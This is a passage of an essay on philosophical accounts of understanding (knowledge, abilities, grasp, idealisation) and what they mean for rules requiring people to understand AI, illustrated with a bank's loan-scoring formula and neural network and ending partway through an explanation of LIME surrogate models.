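# What theories of understanding imply for rules that humans must understand AI

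## What it means to require that people understand AI

Many laws, treaty proposals and safety plans for artificial intelligence (AI) require that a person understand the system. That person may be a citizen subject to a computer's decision, an official who relies on its output, a soldier who launches a weapon, or an employee of the company that built the system. Few of these texts define understanding. Philosophers have worked on a definition for decades without agreeing on one, and a person can understand a given machine according to one account but not another. The choice of account therefore affects what a rule requires, and sometimes whether anybody could comply with it.

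The question here is what humans understand about AI. Whether AI systems themselves understand anything is a separate question with its own literature, including *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026). Answering it would not help much with the rules, because a machine can contain a sophisticated representation of something while the person in front of it has no corresponding understanding (Zhu, Lu and Ding, *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, 2026).

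### A refused loan

Suppose that a bank decides on small loans by a formula:

score = 0.5 × yearly income in thousands of euros − 2 × missed payments + years at the present address

The bank lends to anyone who scores 20 or more. One applicant earns 38,000 euros, has missed two payments and has lived at her address for three years. Her score is 19 − 4 + 3 = 18, so the bank refuses her the loan.

She can use the formula to see why she was refused. She was two points short, and would have got the loan if she had missed one payment instead of two, earned 42,000 euros, or lived at her address for five years. She can also check the clerk's arithmetic. A lawyer who suspects that the bank disadvantages people who move often can see that a year at one address counts as much as 2,000 euros of income. The formula doesn't show why the penalty for a missed payment is 2 rather than 3, or why the passing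 score is 20, but somebody at the bank chose those numbers, and the applicant can ask that person for the reasons.

### Why the question is hard for a neural network

Now the bank replaces the formula with a neural network, a program made of many simple units in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the units before it, multiplies each by a "weight", adds them up and passes on a result. The engineers start with random weights, feed in the records of past borrowers and compare the network's predictions with what those borrowers did. A procedure then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and they repeat this until the predictions are good. Afterwards the engineers can say which records they used and how they measured error, but not how much a missed payment counts against an applicant, because no one decided that. Its effect may be large at one income and tiny at another.

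OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) likewise says that the company's staff design the rules for training its language models, and that the training produces "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher".

The bank need not be hiding anything. It could print every weight, redo the arithmetic by hand for the applicant with 38, 2 and 3, and arrive at the same refusal. The printout would be complete and true, and she would learn almost nothing from it. She would do better to have the bank run the network again with one missed payment and see what happens. This is opacity: a system is opaque when people find it hard to understand because they lack tools or access. In this case they have the access and lack the tools. (A network with three inputs is an easy case, since the bank could chart its output for every plausible applicant. A language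 model takes in thousands of words, and no chart covers those.)

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, are building tools for understanding AI. In work that OpenAI describes, they trained small language models with most weights forced to zero, so that each unit had only a few dozen connections. They then cut each model down to the smallest part that could still do a given task. One task was to close a string of computer code with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that had opened it. The part they found detects the opening mark, registers which kind it is and copies that kind to the end. This part still worked when they removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted the part's few connections. The explanation has therefore passed a serious test, but it covers only how the model chooses a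 closing quotation mark. OpenAI adds that these models are much smaller than the leading ones and that large parts of their computation remain unexplained.

Researchers disagree about how hard ordinary models are to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) repeats the usual view that individual units, or neurons, activate in patterns that match no human concept. Nick Cammarata of the AI start-up Goodfire helped establish that view but rejected it in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that each side of a neuron's activity, positive or negative, has one main function in roughly 90% of cases, and that only 2–4% of cases remain obscure. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. He attributes much of the earlier pessimism to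 weak tools and to design faults in the networks that researchers first studied.

Others are unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% may be so far apart because they measure different things. A list of what every employee of a bank does would not explain why the bank refused a loan, and a label for every neuron would likewise not explain why a model produced a particular output.

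The gap may also widen with size. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 openly available models must keep active per token (a word or piece of a word) to predict almost as well as before. Within each of the four families of standard design, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest because it has so many more. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, an account of a single output would therefore get longer as models grow.

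### What there is to understand

One line of arithmetic covered nearly everything that anyone might want to understand about the formula, but there are at least four separate things to understand about the network.

A rule that people must understand an AI system could refer to any of four things. The first is a single decision, such as why the bank refused a particular applicant. The second is the system's general behaviour, meaning how it treats all kinds of applicants, including kinds it has not processed before. The bank can learn a good deal about this from outside by running many cases. The third is the system's internal workings, meaning its weights and units and what they do. The fourth is the case for the system's safety, which is an argument, with evidence, that using it will not cause unacceptable harm. For the bank, this case might consist of results on last year's borrowers,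 a limit on the size of loans and a human who hears appeals, none of which requires looking inside the network.

A person can be well informed about one of these and ignorant of the rest. A loan officer who has seen ten thousand outputs may predict the next one without any idea of the mechanism. An engineer may know exactly what some group of neurons does and be unable to say whether the bank should be using the model at all. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a wide gap between the low-level mechanisms of neural networks and abstract descriptions of their behaviour, and contrasts this with how people explain one another in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, without needing neuroscience. The comparison is some reason to think that a rule need not always require people to understand the weights, but it is a weaker reason than it looks, because people have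 had a very long time to learn when such explanations can be trusted for other people and almost no time to learn when they can be trusted for networks.

A person can also know what a system is for without knowing any of this. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) adopts the term "functional understanding" for a grasp of what something is supposed to do, as opposed to how it does it. A customer who knows that the network is meant to predict defaults has functional understanding of it, but she cannot tell from that whether its prediction about her was correct.

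### Kinds of understanding

Philosophers also sort understanding by its form. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* sets out three kinds, partly following the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig:

- *Propositional understanding* is understanding that something is so. The applicant understands that the bank has refused her. Some philosophers think this usually comes to no more than knowing it.
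- *Understanding-why* is understanding why a particular thing is so, for example why the bank refused.
- *Objectual understanding* is understanding a whole subject or system. Another philosopher, Stephen Grimm, suggests that what one understands in such cases is like a structure whose parts depend on one another in various ways.

A person can understand why something happened without knowing much about the system involved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a tumble-dryer that does not work because it is unplugged, which even people who could not say how a dryer dries can understand. The applicant is in much the same position when she learns that she would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment. She now has some understanding of why the bank refused her, though she may still know nothing about credit scoring. The boundary between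 understanding-why and objectual understanding is not sharp, however. *Reliability, Faithfulness* reports the view of the philosopher Andrés Páez that, in machine learning, understanding-why is itself a local form of objectual understanding. If he is right, an explanation of one decision always draws on some grasp of the system behind it, so a rule that mentions only the explanation also requires some understanding of the system.

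### The feeling of understanding

None of the three kinds is the same as the feeling that something makes sense. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel stressed this difference in the 1960s. He worried that an answer can relieve a person's puzzlement and still be scientifically worthless, because it has no logical bearing on anything testable. He therefore separated the quality of an explanation from its effect on an audience. *Hempel on scientific understanding* (Hu, 2021) makes a good case that Hempel saw understanding as the aim of explanation, though many later writers thought he had dismissed it altogether. On its reading, he objected only to measuring understanding by a sense of familiarity, which in his words "breeds content, but no insight".

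Suppose the bank writes to the applicant that her existing debts are too high, although the formula contains no term for them. The explanation sounds right to her, and she feels that she understands. She pays off a credit card, applies again and scores 18.

J. D. Trout, another philosopher, took this worry further in 2002 and called understanding irrelevant to knowledge, if not dangerous. Henk de Regt replied in *Discussion note* (2004), and his answer has shaped the debate since. He argues that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, so the feeling's unreliability doesn't discredit understanding itself. He ties understanding instead to a person's skill in using a theory or explanation. This makes understanding depend on the person, a consequence that de Regt, Leonelli and Eigner accept in *Focusing on Scientific Understanding* (2009). They write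 that a theory can explain a phenomenon regardless of its audience, but that understanding is a three-way relation between an explanation, what it explains, and somebody who understands.

Understanding depends on the person, but that doesn't make it a matter of taste. Michael Scriven, an early critic of Hempel, remarked that understanding is no more subjective than knowledge, and that teachers test both in exams. One could test the applicant's understanding in the same way, by asking her what score she would get with a salary of 40,000 euros.

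Some philosophers defend the feeling of understanding. De Regt and colleagues report that Peter Lipton thought it might guide scientists towards good explanations, and that Grimm considers it reliable if the person's background beliefs are accurate. That seems fair for a chemist thinking about chemistry. But most people who deal with an AI system have few accurate beliefs about how such systems work, so Grimm's condition mostly fails where the rules would need it to hold. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often wrongly think they understand even much simpler machines, such as how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle. A survey in which users call an explanation clear is therefore poor evidence of understanding.

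### Four demands and their blanks

Four demands for human understanding of AI are prominent enough to be worth testing:

- The right to an explanation of an automated decision, which European Union law grants in some form, lets a person whom such a decision seriously affects ask for the reasons.
- Meaningful human control is the demand that people direct an autonomous weapon or vehicle closely enough to answer for what it does.
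- Human oversight of high-risk systems requires the people who supervise AI in fields such as hiring or credit to understand it well enough to notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- The demand that developers understand frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, would have companies understand what they have built before they release it or build something stronger.

Stated this briefly, each requirement leaves out who must understand what, how well, and for what purpose. The right to an explanation might be satisfied when the applicant understands the explanation, or only when her lawyer could use it in court. The person who must understand a weapon could be the operator, the commander or the designer, and each is able to understand different things about it. A supervisor who must catch errors needs to know where the system tends to fail, but may not need to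 know anything about its weights. A developer might have to understand the system's internal workings or the case for its safety, and a company might understand the safety case years before it understands the internal workings.

Zhu and colleagues hold that no single standard of understanding fits every requirement, because how much is enough depends on who needs to understand, what they need to understand and why. In their example, a materials scientist and a community representative both understand a technology well enough for their own jobs but know different things about it. They propose that an engineer's requirement also state what help the person may use and, where a test is appropriate, what would show that the person has understood, details that a bare "must understand" leaves open. They tried the proposal out on two invented cases, so their paper does not show that people who work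 to such requirements understand more.

Such a demand is coherent if its blanks can be filled in to make it definite, people can meet it, and meeting it serves the purpose for which anyone wanted it. In the loan example, "The applicant must understand the decision" fails the first condition because it is not yet definite. "The applicant must be able to say what every weight in the network contributes" is definite, but no applicant could do it. "The applicant must report that she finds the explanation clear" is definite and easy to meet, but it fails the third condition because she could meet it after reading the false letter about her debts. A better demand is that she must be able to name one change that would have brought her the loan. She can do that in a minute with the formula, and it helps her if she wants to apply again. The same demand fails if her purpose is to show that the bank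 treats people like her unfairly, because she needs something else for that.

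## Knowing an explanation and being able to use it

Suppose the bank writes to the applicant again and this time truthfully tells her that it refused her the loan because she missed two payments. She believes the letter and can repeat it, but it isn't obvious that she understands why she was refused. Philosophers mostly agree that to understand this, she must grasp the correct explanation. *Grasping* is their usual word for the mental relation to an explanation that someone who only repeats it lacks. Some think that grasping an explanation is simply knowing it, while others think that she must be able to use it, for example to work out what the bank would decide about another applicant.

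### Understanding as knowledge of causes

The older view is that understanding-why is a form of knowledge. Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, traces it back at least to Aristotle and quotes Peter Lipton's version, in which understanding requires no special mental state but "simply more knowledge: knowledge of causes". If this view is right, the applicant has to meet the same conditions as anyone who claims to know something.

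First, what the applicant believes must be true. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, describes a refrigerator that has gone dark and warm. You find the cord unplugged and conclude that this is why it stopped. In fact a short circuit broke it, and someone pulled the plug for fear of fire. You don't understand why the refrigerator stopped, however clear it seems to you. Most philosophers take understanding why something happened to be factive, meaning that nobody can have it on the basis of falsehoods. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an exception, an account on which a person understands something by making reasonable sense of it. But if things only have to make sense to the person concerned, this account wrongly credits understanding to a self-proclaimed psychic, humoured by his friends, who sees a stranger trip and concludes that his powers caused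 it. The bank's false letter about her debts left the applicant in much the same state.

She also needs good grounds, and she must not be right by luck. A letter from the people who hold her file is a good ground, but a neighbour's guess isn't, even if it's correct. Someone who seems to have good grounds can still be right by luck. Grimm imagines that the CIA has drugged Albert's coffee. Albert hallucinates his dog bumping a table and a vase crashing to the floor, and by coincidence this is really happening in front of him. He has the right explanation for the broken vase, but only by luck, because the drug could as easily have made him hallucinate a cat knocking it over.

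Khalifa, in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, treats understanding as a matter of degree. An explanation is correct only if, among other conditions, the factor it cites makes a difference to the outcome, as the missed payments did here. Other things being equal, one person understands an event better than another if she grasps more of the correct explanations, grasps them in more detail, or sees better how they are related. Whether it is right to say that someone understands depends on how close the situation requires her to come to an ideal that nobody could improve on. Khalifa knows how to press the gas pedal, which is enough to understand why his car moves by the standards of the road but not by those of a repair shop. The four demands for human understanding of AI leave open which standard applies.

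Paulina Sliwa also thinks that experts differ from beginners in how much they know, since experts can rule out more rival explanations. The applicant knows that missed payments cost her the loan, and her lawyer may also know that her age and neighbourhood did not.

### Hills's six abilities

Alison Hills thinks that a person can know the right explanation and still not understand. In an example of hers that Grimm discusses, someone learns from a reliable authority that eating meat is wrong because of how animals suffer on modern farms. When a friend asks about eating fish, or animals reared in better conditions, she cannot answer. In a similar case from Duncan Pritchard, a child comes home to a burnt-down house, and the fire chief tells him that faulty wiring caused the fire. The child believes this but has no idea how wiring could start a fire.

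Hills says these people lack "cognitive control" over the matter. This control consists of six abilities. In the loan example, the abilities concern the refusal, which is the fact to be explained, and the two missed payments, which are the reason for it. The missed payments lowered the applicant's score from 22 to 18, and she needed 20.

1. *Follow an explanation that someone else gives.* The clerk goes through the sum with her, and she can see where the four points went.
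2. *Explain the fact in her own words.* She tells her sister that she would have cleared the bar if she had paid every bill, and she doesn't need the letter to do it.
3. *Infer the fact from the reason.* Somebody shows her the deduction and the passing score but not the decision, and she concludes that the bank will refuse.
4. *Infer a similar fact from a similar reason.* Her brother earns 36,000 euros, has missed one payment and has lived at his address for three years. She works out that he would score 19 and advises him to wait a year.
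5. *Given the fact, find the reason.* Knowing only that the bank has refused her, she looks through her file and picks out the missed payments, not the credit card.
6. *Given a similar fact, find its reason.* The bank has refused a colleague who earns 30,000 euros, has never missed a payment and has lived at her address for four years. The applicant sees that this time the low income is to blame.

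The brother and the colleague are the hardest cases. A letter about one decision is little help with them unless the reader can generalize from her own case, and with the bank's neural network even a clever reader may be unable to do this. The effect of a missed payment in that network can vary with income, so she can conclude almost nothing about her brother's chances from a true explanation of her refusal. Her cognitive control therefore depends partly on the system, and the bank can't supply what is missing by wording the letter more carefully.

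### Seeing what depends on what

Grimm accepts much of this. In his 2006 paper, he imagines that the gauges in his old Volkswagen have stopped working and that his mechanic blames a bad ignition switch. He has excellent reason to believe the mechanic but can't see how a switch could cause this. Learning more true statements may not help either. A student can accept every line of a proof on her teacher's word without seeing why the theorem follows.

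Grimm still treats understanding as a kind of knowledge. In the later paper, he argues that there are two ways of knowing a cause. A person can assent to the sentence "the house burned down because of faulty wiring", or she can see how the fire depended on the wiring, that is, how the outcome would have changed if the wiring had been different. A person who sees this dependence can answer what the philosopher James Woodward calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions, and Grimm counts that as understanding.

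In later work described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compares what such a person has in mind to a map of variables joined by arrows, each running from one variable to another that depends on it. The variables have no fixed values, so a person who has taken in the map can set one to any value and follow the arrows to see what else changes. For the bank's formula, arrows run from income, missed payments and years at the address to the score, and from the score to the decision.

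A map is more useful than a list of facts when two variables change together. The applicant would have got the loan if she had earned 42,000 euros. But suppose she moves to another city for a job at that salary. Her years at the present address drop to zero, and her score is 21 − 4 + 0 = 17, one point lower than before. If she knew only that she would have qualified with 42,000 euros, she might well move and then be surprised by a second refusal.

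Pritchard would say that even someone who sees that sound wiring would have prevented the fire doesn't yet understand why it happened, because she must also have some idea how bad wiring starts fires. Grimm prefers to say that she understands a little and the fire chief understands more. Grimm knows that chopping onions makes his eyes water, and a chemist who can name the sulphur compounds understands the same thing better. If knowing about the onions isn't enough, he asks, why should knowing about the compounds be enough, and why not insist on basic physics? That standard would rule out most of what people ordinarily think they understand. This danger is practical with a neural network, because if we ask how the missed payments led to the refusal, and then how each intermediate step led to the next, we end up with the printout of weights again.

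### Recognising what an explanation is about

An applicant might do every sum correctly and still be unsure what "missed payment" means in the letter. She may not know whether it includes a bill she paid three days late, or one she refused to pay because it was wrong. If so, her correct answers to what-if questions are of limited use to her.

Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, bases an account of grasp on this sort of ability. His main example is a biology student learning about "effective population", a number that biologists use in a model instead of the real headcount to correct for simplifying assumptions, such as random mating. The student memorises the formulas and when to use each one, and passes the exam. She believes the right explanations and has excellent grounds for them, because an expert taught her. But she doesn't see why the model should use any number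 other than the headcount, and she can't handle cases that aren't in the book. According to Strevens, we grasp a property to the extent that we can recognise instances of it. One person grasps it better than another if she recognises instances more reliably or recognises a greater variety of them.

She must do so without help from other people, though she may use instruments if she could put them to work herself. A museum visitor who can pick out the trilobites only because each one has a label does not meet this condition. After the Second World War, physics laboratories hired people with no training in physics to inspect photographs for the tracks of protons and other particles. Some became extremely good at it, but Strevens thinks they had little grasp of what a proton is, partly because they had no idea how to produce the photographs. Many people who supervise AI are in a similar position.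 A loan officer whose screen marks certain applications as "atypical" can sort them without error, but if she has only the mark to go by, she has no grasp of what makes an application atypical.

Strevens disagrees with Hills about whether grasping an idea requires being able to use it. A child who has just learned the definition of a prime number can check whether 41 is prime but can do hardly anything else with the idea. Strevens says that she still grasps it firmly, and that what she lacks is further understanding of numbers. This is a fair point about primes, but for the purposes of a rule, his test looks more like an addition to Hills's list than a rival to it, because he developed it mainly for simple properties and left for later the causal relations that any explanation of a refusal involves.

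### The applicant and the loan officer

The accounts give different verdicts on two people who deal with the bank's neural network. The applicant has only her letter, which is true. A loan officer has watched the network for years and correctly predicts nine in ten of its decisions, but he can't say what drives them. Suppose people who are short of money tend to apply in the last week of the month, and the officer has been going by the date on the form without quite noticing.

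If understanding-why is just knowledge of the cause, the applicant has it and the officer doesn't. Hills would presumably deny it to both, because the applicant can't predict the outcome of her brother's case, and the officer, who can, would give the wrong reason for it or none. Grimm could credit the applicant with a little understanding, so long as she sees that the bank might have accepted her if she had paid her bills. He would credit the officer with less, because the officer can predict decisions but doesn't know what would change them. For example, if the officer told an applicant to come back on the third of the month, doing so wouldn't help her.

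That verdict on the officer seems right. If so, anyone who tests understanding by counting correct predictions has to include cases in which the usual signs mislead, such as the same application with a different date.

The applicant's case is more contested. Khalifa and Emily Sullivan both object that philosophers who emphasise abilities underestimate what ordinary knowledge involves. Sullivan argues, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, that a driver knows a traffic light is red only if she would also have got the colour right had it been green. Her ordinary knowledge of the colour therefore already includes an ability to keep up with changes. Khalifa calls the abilities involved in understanding "especially unspecial", because scientists exercise them whenever they test an explanation and discard a bad one. His general challenge in *EMU Defended* is that the theory of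 how we know explanations already provides any philosophical idea worth having about scientific understanding. On this view, the applicant has ordinary knowledge of one relevant truth, and she would understand more if she knew more of them.

It remains open whether knowing more truths is always enough for understanding. The bank could print a table with the network's decision for every combination of income, missed payments and years at an address. The applicant would know that every line is true, and if her brother asked about his chances, she could look up the answer. It is at least doubtful that she would see how the decisions depend on missed payments. The bank could add lines that describe the pattern, but she might only look those up too. Grimm compares this to a dialogue by Lewis Carroll in which a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument, but accepting them turns out to be different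 from seeing that the conclusion follows.

I think this would favour the ability side, except that a defender of the knowledge view can deny that the applicant really knows a truth she can't use. Grimm suspects that the child who repeats what the fire chief told him doesn't really know it either. But a defender who gives this reply requires the same abilities as Hills and disagrees with her only about terminology.

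### Being right by accident

An overseer at the bank stops a refusal because she thinks the network has misread a salary, and in this case she is right. But refusals that look like this one nearly always have another cause, and she would have blamed the salary for those too.

She resembles Becky in Grimm's example, who sees a chestnut shatter as a blacksmith brings his hammer down on it. Usually his anvil is so hot that the chestnuts burst by themselves, and he amuses himself by timing the hammer to graze them as they burst. Today he forgot to heat the anvil, so the blow did break the chestnut. Becky has identified the cause, but in that workshop she would be wrong 99 times out of 100, and Grimm concludes that she doesn't understand why the chestnut shattered.

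Others are more lenient. Jonathan Kvanvig argues that once a person's beliefs are true and she sees how they fit together, it doesn't matter how she came by them. His example is a reader who learns about the Comanches from the only accurate book on a shelf of bad ones. Strevens is inclined to agree, because he thinks how secure a belief is and how directly a person grasps its object are separate merits. Pritchard and Hills take a middle position. They think we can gain understanding from a good source surrounded by bad ones, but not from a source that is right by chance.

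A rule about overseers doesn't have to wait for philosophers to settle this debate. The bank needs an overseer who will keep being right, and one in Becky's position will halt many sound decisions before she is right again. An overseer who learned her job from the only accurate manual in the office will keep being right, whatever philosophers call her state of mind, but a new colleague might learn from one of the inaccurate ones. The bank should therefore test its overseers on many cases and check its manuals.

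Misleading evidence can also stop people from using an explanation they understand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Finnur Dellsén holds that someone who has correctly worked out how an engine runs still understands it after hearing, wrongly, that her informant was unreliable. He may be right, but an overseer who is wrongly told that her training was mistaken may not dare to overrule the network, and then her understanding doesn't protect anyone.

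### The illusion of explanatory depth

The easiest way to find out whether people understand a system is to ask them. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil examined how far such answers can be trusted. In their first study, sixteen Yale graduate students rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood everyday devices, including zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of these devices work and rated themselves again. Next, they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism and read an expert's description, giving further ratings along the way.

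The students' ratings fell once they had tried to explain. The ratings rose again when the students judged what they understood after reading the expert's explanation, so the fall wasn't simply modesty. Rozenblit and Keil called the effect an illusion of explanatory depth and found it in other groups of students. It was much weaker when they asked people about facts such as the capitals of countries, about procedures, or about the plots of films. People seem to be better at judging whether they know a capital than whether they could explain a lock. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, likewise take the experiments to show that people are systematically overconfident about their understanding.

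These studies tested small groups of students on household devices, so we don't know how large the effect would be among bank staff who work with software. It could be smaller. Rozenblit and Keil suspected that people mistake what they can see in a device for what they know about it, and a neural network has no visible parts. But people usually see a screen with coloured bars and highlighted words rather than the network itself, and these could mislead them in the same way.

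An operator who ticks a box marked "I understand how this system works" may be sincere but wrong, so her employer can't use the tick as proof of compliance. Having her write out an explanation first would help, but someone could then assess the explanation itself, leaving little reason to ask how well she thinks she understands.

### What a rule would have to check

If knowing the cause of a decision is enough to understand it, a true notice can satisfy a rule that people must understand the decision. An inspector would check that the notice was correct, that it reached the applicant, and that she had reason to trust it and could follow the words. Philosophers dispute whether understanding can pass from one person to another in this way. A bank could meet this standard cheaply for every refusal. If understanding requires abilities, the inspector has to check what people can do after reading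 the notice.

Speith and colleagues propose this for explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people. They sort the relevant abilities into six clusters and illustrate them with a system that ranks job applicants. Researchers have already measured most of the six in experiments.

| Ability | In the hiring example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | The hiring manager sees that the system has ranked April tenth | Most researchers take it for granted; one could ask what the number means |
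| Assessing | April judges whether her rejection was appropriate | People choose between equally accurate systems that use different strategies |
| Predicting | A job consultant expects the system to rank April high | People forecast the output for cases they have not seen |
| Intervening | April adds information that improves her rank, or a developer alters the system | People say which values must change to give another result, or improve a faulty system |
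| Explaining | The manager gives April the reasons for her rejection | People find the source of a system's failures |
| Designing | A developer specifies the parts of a fair and accurate system and how they work together | No experiments known to Speith and colleagues; in principle, people could rebuild a network by setting its weights by hand |

The list runs roughly from the easiest ability to the most demanding, with intervening and explaining on the same level, but there are exceptions. For example, someone who doesn't know the job market may be able to explain how the system produced a ranking but unable to judge whether the ranking is good. Training a neural network doesn't count as designing it, because the engineers haven't specified how it works, so most people who build such systems lack the most demanding ability on the list.

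Like Zhu and colleagues, Speith and colleagues fit the requirement to the person's purpose, so they don't want everyone to reach the highest level possible. April must be able to assess her rejection if she wants to know whether it was unfair. An auditor must assess statistics for the whole system and predict whether it will keep treating groups fairly, and a developer who has to repair an unfair system must be able to intervene in it. Someone drafting a rule could name which of these abilities a person needs instead of writing "understand".

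People can fake some of these performances or get them right by chance. An applicant may recite an explanation she doesn't understand, and anyone can guess the output of a system that has only two. Speith and colleagues would ask her to rephrase the explanation and make predictions for a range of altered cases. The number of cases matters because a person who tosses a coin will get one loan decision right half the time, but nine or more out of ten only about once in a hundred attempts. (The ten should include about as many acceptances as refusals, or she could do well by answering "refused" every time.) Speith and colleagues also rule out self-reports, and recommend particular care where the people who supply an explanation and the people who receive it have opposing interests. A bank that wants to avoid appeals has a motive to send letters that satisfy applicants without helping them understand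 the decision.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan objects to defining interpretability by abilities. She thinks that what people can do with an interpretable system is a consequence of its interpretability and doesn't tell us what interpretability is. A similar objection applies to understanding, since someone may understand a decision but fail a test because she is shy or doesn't speak the examiner's language. Speith and colleagues concede that abilities may not capture all of understanding and say that they wanted a useful concept, not a definition. That is a reasonable choice for a rule, since an inspector can observe only what people do, but the examiner should provide an interpreter for anyone who needs one.

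Krishnan also asks why we should seek understanding at all when we could aim directly at fairness or safety. This is somewhat persuasive for an auditor, who can count refusals if the worry is that the bank refuses too many people who move often. It is less persuasive for an applicant who wants to contest her own refusal, because she can't learn what went wrong in her case from figures about other people.

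A bank can examine the staff who oversee its network, and retrain or replace those who fail. But it can't make every refused applicant sit a test, and applicants who did badly should still have a right to an explanation. The bank could instead test its explanation letter by sending it to a few hundred people similar to its applicants, with the details of an invented case, and asking each of them to name a change that would have got the loan approved. If most of them can't, the bank should rewrite the letter. Speith and colleagues say that researchers have yet to establish which experiments best measure these abilities, so for now the pass mark for such a letter would be partly a guess.

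## Understanding through simplified models

A printout of the weights in a bank's neural network is complete and true, but nobody can follow it. Any explanation short enough for an applicant to follow will leave things out and will probably get some things wrong. Most philosophers think that understanding why something happened is factive, meaning that it requires a true explanation. If they are right, a partly false explanation might seem to give the applicant no understanding. Catherine Elgin, a philosopher at Harvard, thinks this standard is too strict, because much of science would fail it.

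### Felicitous falsehoods

Elgin's main example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas (R is a constant). A physicist can use it to work out that halving the volume at a steady temperature doubles the pressure. The model behind the law treats molecules as perfect spheres that take up no space and don't attract one another. In her summary of *True Enough* (2017), she describes the model as "strictly true of nothing", yet it highlights important features of actual gases.

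How much the falsehood matters depends on the conditions. For carbon dioxide at 27 °C and ordinary atmospheric pressure, the law agrees to within half a percent with the van der Waals equation, which allows for the size and attraction of molecules, so a person filling a balloon can ignore the difference. When the same gas is compressed to a fiftieth of its volume, the law gives a pressure about 25% higher than the van der Waals equation does, which is too large a difference for a person designing a pressure tank to ignore.

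Elgin calls such a simplification a *felicitous falsehood*, meaning that it is not true but reveals what matters for the purpose at hand. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, Elgin (2022) points out that scientists have long had an equation for gases to which they can add terms until it is as precise as they like. They still use the simple law because the extra terms would obscure how pressure, volume and temperature are related. She also describes a model of a dripping tap that, for the moment just before a drop breaks off, treats the water as a line and leaves out gravity. A calculation that included everything would be more accurate, but nobody could see from it that gravity makes no difference at that point.

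A model of this kind supports some conclusions and not others. Elgin compares it to a paint sample. A customer can learn the paint's colour from the sample, but would be wrong to conclude that the paint comes in small rectangles. A falsehood that helps answer one question can ruin the answer to another. An economist may treat car buyers as perfectly rational, because their quirks cancel out across the market, but a psychologist who made the same assumption while studying why teenage boys like flashy cars would leave out the quirks she is trying to explain.

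Elgin's other well-known example is Copernicus's theory that the Earth travels around the sun in a circle. Kepler replaced the circle with an ellipse, and astronomers now say only that the Earth and the sun move relative to each other. A central claim of Copernicus's theory was therefore false, but Elgin thinks the theory greatly improved people's understanding of the planets, and that Kepler's improved it further.

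### Using a law without believing it

The usual reply is that scientists use idealisations without believing them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Duncan Pritchard suggests that a physicist using the ideal gas law need not have any false beliefs about gases. A physicist who took the law literally would seem to understand gases less well than colleagues who did not.

*Veritism refuted?* (Nawar 2019) develops this reply in detail. Accepting a claim means using it as a premise for some purpose, while believing it means taking it to be true. The physicist accepts that molecules take up no space, but she believes only that their size makes no practical difference at low pressure, which is true. It is also true that PV is *approximately* equal to nRT. Nawar concludes that anyone who recognises an idealisation as an idealisation has grasped a truth, and that this truth can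 play every role in understanding that Elgin assigns to the falsehood.

Elgin agrees that people should accept felicitous falsehoods without believing them, but she objects to building the qualifications into the law. If a teacher says that a law holds only under certain conditions, her students will infer that it is useless elsewhere, although it may be nearly right there too. Nawar answers that the teacher can add that the law is a good rule of thumb in other cases. He also thinks that what students infer from the teacher's wording has no bearing on how well she understands gases.

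This reply suits the gas law better than it suits Copernicus, who believed that the planets really moved in circles. A philosopher who wants to keep understanding factive needs a different reply for him, perhaps that he understood the planets through the truths in his theory, such as their order from the sun, despite the circles. *The truth about better understanding?* argues that even a strictly factive account of understanding can accommodate both idealisations and false theories that advance science.

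*Non-Factive Understanding*, by Doyle, Egan and colleagues, calls the interpretation of the ideal gas law arguably the front line of this debate. But the two sides have moved closer together. Potochnik's *Abandoning Veritism* sides with Elgin but reports wide agreement that idealisations help people to understand and that some requirement of accuracy remains. A legislator can therefore leave the question of factivity open. On either view, the applicant should know that the explanation she receives is a simplification and roughly where it stops being reliable.

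### How to make a surrogate model

Computer scientists often simplify a neural network by building a *surrogate model*, a model fitted to imitate a complex one but simple enough for people to follow. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced the best-known method, LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations"), in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). The method is local because the surrogate has to imitate the complex model only near one case, and model-agnostic because it works on any model without examining its internal workings.

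Suppose that the bank's network outputs each applicant's risk of default, and that the bank lends if this is below 10%. For the applicant with an income of 38,000 euros and two missed payments, the output is 14%. The bank could make a surrogate for her case as follows:

1. *Vary the input.* A program invents applicants who differ from her in some respect. Two of them have one and three missed payments. Three others have incomes of 34,000, 42,000 and 80,000 euros.
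2. *Query the network.* The program runs the network on each of them. The risk is 9% with one missed payment and 19% with three. For the three incomes it is 16%, 12% and 11%.
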